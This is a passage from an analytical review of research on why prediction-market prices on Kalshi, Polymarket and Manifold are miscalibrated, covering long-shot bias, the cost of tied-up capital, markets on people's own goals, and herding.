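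Several departures from rationality could pull prices towards 50 cents. If traders ignore one another's information, the price is roughly their average belief. In the earlier example, that average was 54%, while the pooled probability was 83.5%. If traders rely on past prices, a contract that opens near 50 cents moves away from it too slowly. Copying is a less likely cause, because traders who mistook copied bets for independent evidence would make prices too extreme.

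The cost of tying up money has the same effect even when traders make no mistakes. Suppose an event in two years has a 90% chance of happening and a safe investment pays 5% a year. Buying "yes" beats the safe investment only if "yes" costs less than 81.6 cents, and buying "no" does so only if "yes" costs more than 90.9 cents. A risk-neutral trader who knows the correct probability therefore won't trade at prices in between, most of which are below 90 cents.

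It is uncertain how much longer horizons reduce prediction markets' accuracy. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites an earlier study of the exchange Intrade that found long-horizon errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points. In Maresca's own simulations, which used language models as traders, lengthening the horizon from four days to two years added only 0.72 points of error. Paying interest on open positions in the simulations removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of wealth in the market from 17% to 62%. Kalshi began paying such interest in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, so as of February 2026 too few long-term contracts had resolved to test this result with real prices.

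Tied-up money could help explain why sports prices are well calibrated a few days ahead and much too cautious more than a month ahead. It can't explain why political prices are too cautious in the last hour, when a trader gives up almost no interest. Le calculates that fees under Kalshi's formula average 1.2 to 1.3 cents per contract and vary too little between subjects to account for the differences in calibration.

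A taste for long shots could also push prices too close to 50 cents. If people overpay for a contract on an unlikely event at 5 cents, the opposite contract is too cheap at 95 cents. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for this pattern in 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The loss was 6.3 cents when each contract had equal weight. When the researchers grouped related contracts into events, such as all the candidates in an election, and gave each event equal weight, buyers gained 4.1 cents.

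The average return on long shots can change sign depending on whether it is calculated per contract or per event. Suppose one event has ten long shots that lose 20% on average and another has a single long shot that gains 50%. The average return is −14% per contract but +15% per event. On Polymarket, events with many contracts tended to have worse returns for long-shot buyers, so a pattern that looks general may come mostly from those events.

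Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe narrowed down the causes of the losses on long shots. The losses also occurred in markets without reported fees, among experienced accounts, and where traders needed less cash to bet against a long shot. Accounts that regularly bought long shots did no worse than occasional buyers, which is evidence that the losses don't come from a fixed group of especially poor gamblers. But it is still hard to distinguish a widespread taste for long shots from a widespread mistake about small probabilities.

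Some mispricing comes from the type of contract. Moshrefi found that Kalshi parlays, which pay only if several teams all win, cost more than the individual prices multiplied together, and that the excess grew with the number of teams. For example, if three independent games are priced at 60 cents each, a parlay on all three should cost 21.6 cents. Parlays were too expensive even when the individual prices were almost perfectly calibrated, so the excess came from a markup on the combination, not from poor information about the games.

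Researchers could separate these causes by asking traders for their own probabilities. If neglect were the cause, traders' average belief would be close to the price. If tied-up money were the cause, traders would know that the price was wrong but choose not to correct it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from trading records alone, and Le does not claim to identify the cause.

### Popular contracts and hard questions

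*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether money on Polymarket flows to the most visible contracts at the expense of accuracy. The researchers could score 679 of the 1,000 largest markets. They counted a market as "high information" if its price a week before the result was within 25 points of the outcome, scored as 0 or 100.

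515 of the 679 markets passed this test, and they accounted for 68% of the money traded. The pass rate was 89% among the most popular quarter of markets and 71% among the rest. Only 19 of the popular markets failed, but they accounted for 22% of the money traded, mostly in markets on the 2024 American presidential election.

The test Mancino and colleagues use to judge whether markets are well calibrated largely measures how uncertain the events were. A price of 50 cents always fails, even for a fair coin toss. The contract on a Trump victory failed because it cost 66.7 cents a week before he won, an error of 33 points. Even if the true probability had been exactly 66.7%, the expected error would have been 44 points. Hype, copying or an ordinary close race could each cause this kind of failure, and the score doesn't show which one did. The researchers note that most of the 19 contracts concerned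 events that were hard to forecast.

### Bets on other people's goals

On Manifold, unlike in most markets, researchers sometimes know who has the private information, because people open markets on whether they will achieve their own goals, such as finishing a thesis draft by Friday. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 6,150 of these markets. Final prices averaged 49.4%, but 45% of the events happened. In markets about outside events, opened by other people, the average error was only 0.9 percentage points.

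The overpricing appeared within a day. Nearly all the markets opened at 50%. Observers then lowered the price of outside events by 4.5 points on average, towards the rate at which such events happen. They lowered the price of people's goals by only 0.8 points, though people also achieved their goals less than half the time.

Chen and colleagues suggest that prices were too high because observers either hoped the person would succeed or treated her stated goal as evidence that she would. Markets on unwanted outcomes, such as a relapse, were not overpriced, which is consistent with both explanations. Observers copying the person's own optimistic bets can't be the main cause, because prices were also too high in markets where she never traded. Observers raised the price slightly in those markets, so attachment to the opening price can't explain all of the overpricing either.

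Market prices were less accurate for people's goals (Brier score 0.105) than for outside events (0.049), mainly because prices did a poor job of separating the goals people would achieve from those they wouldn't. Optimism was a smaller problem, and correcting for average optimism improved later forecasts by only 1.5%.

The person whose goal the market was about seems to have held the information missing from the price. Her trades accounted for 38% of the price's movement towards the outcome, compared with 9% for people who opened markets on outside events, and almost half of her contribution came in the last day. Others could see her holdings, but these added little to the price as a predictor of the result, so there was no clear sign that observers overlooked what her trades revealed. For most of the market's life, she hadn't traded on what she knew. Some of what looked like knowledge may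 have been control over the outcome, since she could work harder towards the goal and usually decided how the market resolved. The markets used play money, so the incentive to correct prices was weak.

### Momentum, reversal and herding

If traders neglect what others know, price changes should continue. If they follow trends, price changes should continue and then reverse, and if they bet at random, price changes should reverse. In live basketball markets, prices adjust slowly, so their changes continue for a few minutes. Angelini and De Angelis also found a hint of continuation over the day before each game, when a 10-point rise in the price went with a 13-point rise in the chance of winning, but the extra 3 points were well within the margin of error.

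In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) studied more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 American presidential campaign. Daily price changes were weakly correlated or tended to reverse, and identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges. According to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, price changes in 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets were negatively correlated from one day to the next. Clinton told the outlet that much of the volatility came from traders reacting to the market rather than to political news.

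The 58% figure may be weaker evidence than it seems. With about 35 daily changes, the usual estimate of this correlation is slightly too low on average, and we calculate that about 57% of estimates would be negative even if prices moved at random. The 58% is therefore almost exactly what chance would produce if it includes every negative estimate, but strong evidence of reversal if it includes only statistically significant ones. Even then, herding need not be the cause. When buyers pay 51 cents and sellers receive 49, the last price of the day can bounce between the two, producing reversals even if no trader has changed their mind.

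A Kalshi spokesman objected to the study's accuracy scores and said calibration was the right measure. Clinton replied that the main finding concerned price movements, which calibration doesn't measure. But weakly correlated movements don't necessarily mean the odds on the exchanges were far apart. Two prices can stay close for weeks and still have weakly correlated daily changes if each has its own short-lived noise.

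*Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) estimates which of nine betting venues led the others during the same election. Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair together accounted for nearly 85% of the information share, a standard measure of where lasting price changes originate. A measure of who moved first can't distinguish whether traders elsewhere were learning from prices that reflected better information or copying mistaken ones.

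Online discussion may also influence traders. *The Conversation Turns First* (Sultan and Morstatter, 2026) compares trades with comments in 79 non-political Polymarket markets. In 23 of the 27 testable markets, comments shifted against the leading outcome before it lost the lead. But adding the comments to market data did not clearly improve forecasts of when the lead would change. Commenters may have influenced traders, or both may have been reacting to the same news at different speeds.

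Some traders copy others. Polymarket's transactions are public, so people can find accounts with a profitable record and repeat their trades automatically. Jia (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, built such a system and found that past profits were hard to reproduce this way. That result concerns the copiers' returns; to measure the effect on prices, researchers would need to check whether the price overshoots and then reverses after a widely copied account trades, and compare it with the price after similar trades by accounts that nobody copies.
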